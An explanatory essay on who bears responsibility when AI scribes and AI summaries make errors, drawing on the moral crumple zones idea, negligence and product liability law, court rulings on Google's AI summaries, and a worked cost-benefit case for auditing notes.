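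When many people share responsibility for an outcome, each can blame the others. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. The doctor assumes that the hospital tested the AI scribe, the hospital assumes that the doctor will catch the scribe's errors, and the company assumes that its customers do both. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but nobody has checked whether the scribe's notes leave out allergies.

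The remedy is to allocate duties before anything goes wrong. A contract could require the company to report known faults within two days. A named hospital manager could be responsible for auditing the notes and have the power to switch the scribe off. The clinic doctor could then have enough time for one specific task, confirming allergies and medicines before signing. The parties would still share responsibility for the result, but an investigator could tell who had failed to do what.

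### Moral crumple zones

In practice, blame often lands on the person closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who had limited control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then stuck open and the water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

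Newspapers blamed human error, focusing on the last people to touch the controls. The operators had made the accident much worse, but Elish points out that their instruments had misled them, and that managers had known about the blocked filters for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

The signing doctor could easily end up in the same position. If the hospital says that "a clinician failed to review the note", the statement may be true, but it won't tell readers about the one-minute limit or the company's 30 reports. The NHS's description of the London diabetes case as a "one-off case of human error" had a similar effect.

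One objection to applying Elish's idea here is that the doctor had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. The operators had false readings, while the doctor had heard the patient describe the allergy and could have added it to the note in five words. This is a fair point about the individual note, but it doesn't apply to how often the scribe made such errors or the time available to find them.

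Another objection is that operators are sometimes careless. Elish opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and she describes the possible criminal case against the safety driver. American crash investigators later concluded that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticized Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. The case supports Elish's worry about where blame goes, but the driver did deserve some of it.

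People also worry that doctors will stop checking notes if nobody blames them for mistakes. Some fear of blame probably does make people more careful. But it doesn't give doctors more time to read, and it encourages a doctor who finds an old omission to correct it quietly. The hospital then never gets the report that would have exposed the pattern. The best compromise is probably to hold doctors responsible for duties they have the time and information to perform, and managers responsible for everything else.

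### Negligence claims over AI scribes

No court appears to have decided a malpractice claim over an error in an AI scribe's note, and Healthcare Dive reported on 3 September 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer, told the publication that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because such claims take a long time to go through the courts. Scribes only came into wide use in 2025, so the lack of rulings is weak evidence of how much harm they do.

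The publicly known lawsuits over AI scribes are about privacy, and the two described here don't depend on whether any note was accurate. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a class action filed in California in April 2026, alleging that Sutter Health and MemorialCare illegally recorded patients' conversations. Van Alstin's *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* reports another from Ohio, alleging that a hospital let its supplier take recordings away and use them to improve the supplier's products.

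Existing negligence law would apply to the allergy case without much difficulty. According to Unutzer, an American patient must usually prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury for which the law allows damages. American courts have held that doctors have a duty to keep competent records and that a faulty record can cause an unnecessary operation. Unutzer considers the risk of liability low for any single note, because the scribe would have to make a serious error, the doctor miss it and the patient suffer harm as a result. The risk grows with the number of notes and with the number of doctors who know the patient only from the record.

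English law requires much the same elements. Under the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what they did. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, judges have been able to reject a common practice that does not withstand logical analysis. A doctor who skimmed an AI-drafted summary because everyone in the department did so could therefore cite that practice as a defence, but a court might reject it.

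The patient may first have trouble proving that she mentioned the allergy, because the note doesn't contain it and the first doctor may have forgotten. The recording would settle the question, if it still exists and she can get it. A Washington state court ruled on 7 August 2026 that a patient had no right to the scribe's recording of her appointment. According to Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, state law lets clinics withhold information compiled solely for "administrative purposes", and the judge put the recording in that category because doctors used it to prepare the written record.

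The American Medical Association had supported the clinic, arguing that recordings are temporary aids like dictation or handwritten notes and contain no professional judgement. That is a sensible reason to leave a recording out of the medical record. But a recording can also be the only evidence of what a patient said, and handwritten notes are much less complete. The ruling comes from a single trial court and concerns a patient's right to request her records, not whether a judge could order the clinic to hand over a recording in a malpractice suit. If other courts follow it, though, patients may have to sue to find out whether they have a case.

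### What lawyers must check

Lawyers have more specific guidance on summaries than doctors do. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the profession's existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand what a tool can and cannot do, protect clients' confidences, and supervise colleagues who use it. They remain responsible for the work, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task.

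In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarize a large set of long contracts. The lawyer need not read every contract if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the documents and found them accurate. In terms of the hospital example, the association allows a good sampling audit to replace some of the checking.

This is more realistic than requiring someone to compare every summary with its source, and it puts the effort where it can reveal a pattern of errors. But a lawyer who finds no errors in 30 test summaries can only rule out an error rate above about 10%. The rate could still be 5%, which may be far too high if a single missed clause could cause a merger to fail. The opinion does not set a sample size, and it is advisory because the states make the binding rules for lawyers.

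### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against the provider. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A patient has to show that the product was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but she does not have to prove that the provider was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

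Three of its provisions would help the patient in the allergy case. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided she shows that this is likely. Someone else's mistake, such as the doctor's failure to catch the omission, does not reduce the company's liability to her, though the company could still try to recover part of the compensation from the hospital.

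The patient might still lose. The company could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection from a product sold to write drafts for human review, and that one omission doesn't make the product defective. It could also cite the directive's recital that information as such is not a product. A medical note is information, but the patient's complaint would be about the software that wrote it. Courts have not yet had to apply that distinction to summaries.

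Scribes that were on sale before the deadline stay under the 1985 rules, but it may be hard to decide whether a scribe that has since been given a new model still counts as the same product. The directive does not apply in Great Britain, and it leaves claims against hospitals and doctors to national law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### Search companies and false summaries

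Courts have gone further in cases about search engines, where no professional signs the summary. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "fraud scheme" saw an AI summary that linked the company to subscription traps and invented invoices. Google's software had confused the publisher with other businesses. On 28 May, the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

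German courts usually hold a search engine liable for other people's statements only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. Google asked for the same treatment, but the judges refused because the summary was Google's own statement. According to PPC Land, they reached this view partly because the summary connected the publisher with other companies in ways that none of the cited web pages did. Google alone controlled the software that made the connection. It could not use the links as a defense either, since the summary read as a complete answer and gave people no reason to check.

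The court was also concerned that the publisher would have no one to sue if Google wasn't responsible, because the false claims did not appear on the web pages themselves. This is a good argument, and it helps to explain why so much of the responsibility in medicine falls on the doctor who signs the note. The law always treats a human as the author of a hospital note, regardless of who or what wrote it.

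The Munich ruling is narrower than some commentators suggest. It is a preliminary injunction that ordered Google to stop making the claims but did not award damages, and Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that Google will appeal. Vetrugno goes further in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concluding that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system says. Vetrugno also describes decisions in Hamburg and Hamm that point the same way as the Munich ruling on different legal grounds, and Germany's highest civil court may consider the question in an appeal from Hamm. In an earlier Frankfurt case, surgeons lost because the judges did not find the disputed summary false when read as a whole, but the judges accepted that Google could be liable for a false summary.

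American cases are at an earlier stage. A solar company, Wolf River Electric, sued Google in 2025 over AI-generated claims about a nonexistent lawsuit by the state attorney general. A Delaware court has allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a claim over statements by Google's chatbots, according to OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026). That case is about invented answers, not search summaries. All these suits concern damage to reputation, so they give little help to a reader who was hurt by relying on a false summary.

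### The legal opinion on asylum summaries

When a government department uses the summary, people can challenge how it made its decision without proving negligence. In March 2026 the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it commissioned from three barristers on the Home Office's asylum tools. The opinion is not a ruling, but it sets out duties that courts already recognize.

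The first is a duty to inquire. Since a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, English courts have required public bodies to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before they decide. The barristers argue that this duty is stricter in asylum cases because a mistake can lead to someone's death. They say the Home Office should have checked how often the summaries were wrong, whether they affected the quality of decisions, whether they were biased and whether something other than AI could save as much time. It should then keep monitoring. This is close to a legal duty to set and test an error tolerance.

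The barristers see no problem with an official using a summary if the official also considers the whole transcript properly. But if the official relies on the summary instead, and it omits something relevant, the decision may be unlawful because the official failed to consider material evidence. Having software process the evidence does not meet the official's legal duty to consider it.

They also argue that applicants have a right to know the department is using AI and to see the summary. Applicants are well placed to correct it, and data protection law separately gives people the right to see their personal data and have mistakes put right. In response to a freedom of information request, the Home Office said it would not tell applicants because the tool is an extra aid and officials still have to review the full transcript.

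The barristers cite the 9% of summaries that specialists rejected in the pilot, but officials never saw those, so the figure is mainly a reason to worry about the live system. The barristers also could not find clear guidance telling officials to read all the evidence, but the minister has since told Parliament that officials must do so. Neither point weakens the argument for showing applicants the summary, which would take little effort.

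The government's AI Playbook tells departments to test their tools and be open about them. The barristers doubt that the Home Office has a direct legal duty to follow it, but they think judges would take it into account. Open Rights Group says the Home Office has since confirmed that it did not follow the Playbook's principles, and that it referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots took place before the Playbook came out in February 2025, but the full launch of both tools came afterwards.

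### An investigation into who thinks they are accountable

In August 2026, England's safety investigators, HSSIB, opened an investigation of AI scribes that bears directly on the allergy case. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* lists three subjects: how scribes have contributed or may contribute to harm, what the risks are, and how people understand accountability for the tools' safety, both in hospitals and nationally. The investigators can ask doctors, managers and suppliers who is responsible for looking for missing allergies. If each believes that somebody else is doing it, the investigators can discover that without waiting for an injury.

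By law, HSSIB does not assign blame or liability, which should make people more willing to talk to it. It has already found signs that hospitals' systems for recognizing and reporting AI-related incidents are still underdeveloped. Its report may therefore give a better account of how responsibility becomes unclear than of how often patients are hurt.

### When a misjudgement is excusable

The hospital in the allergy case might admit that it misjudged the stakes but say that the mistake was reasonable. Sometimes this is a good excuse. A hospital that piloted a scribe in early 2024 had little published evidence on omissions, and people do not deserve blame for not knowing what nobody had yet found out.

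The excuse is weaker if the hospital could have found out cheaply. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that somebody was careless if they failed to take a precaution whose burden was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The same rule can be applied to running an audit. Suppose a hospital can compare 500 notes with their recordings for £10,000, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the scribe drops allergies from one note in 1,000. If it does, the hospital's 200,000 notes a year will contain 200 such omissions. Doctors will miss half of them, at an average cost of £10,000 each, or £1 million a year in total.

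An audit of 500 notes has about a 39% chance of including at least one of these omissions. If finding one leads the hospital to correct the fault, the audit prevents an expected loss of

0.10 × 0.39 × £1,000,000 = £39,000 a year,

almost four times its cost. The inputs are invented, and a hospital that had good reason to put the chance of such a fault at 1% would reach the opposite answer. But by late 2026 several audits had found that scribes leave out or misstate allergies and medicines. A large hospital can no longer easily claim that the possibility hadn't occurred to it, and the fact that other hospitals also skipped the audit would not necessarily save it under *Bolitho*.

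The hospital also needs to know how much evidence should lead it to reclassify the scribe. Suppose its limit is one missing allergy in 10,000 drafts, and it checks 500. If the scribe were within the limit, the chance of finding at least one missing allergy would be about 5%, and the chance of finding at least two would be about one in 800. Finding one is a reason to check many more notes immediately, and finding two should be enough to stop treating the scribe as low-stakes for allergies. A warning from the supplier about the same product should carry nearly as much weight as the hospital's own findings, while an audit of unnamed scribes is mainly a reason to test. A new use of the notes can also be enough reason to reclassify the scribe, as with the diabetes letters.

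The hospital could reclassify the scribe without switching it off, by stopping it from writing anything about allergies and having doctors enter them by hand. The hospital would also have to check and correct the notes the scribe has already filed. If the supplier had warned the hospital three months after the woman's clinic appointment, the hospital would still have had three months to search the recordings for mentions of penicillin and correct her record. An innocent mistake in choosing the scribe would not excuse failing to do that.
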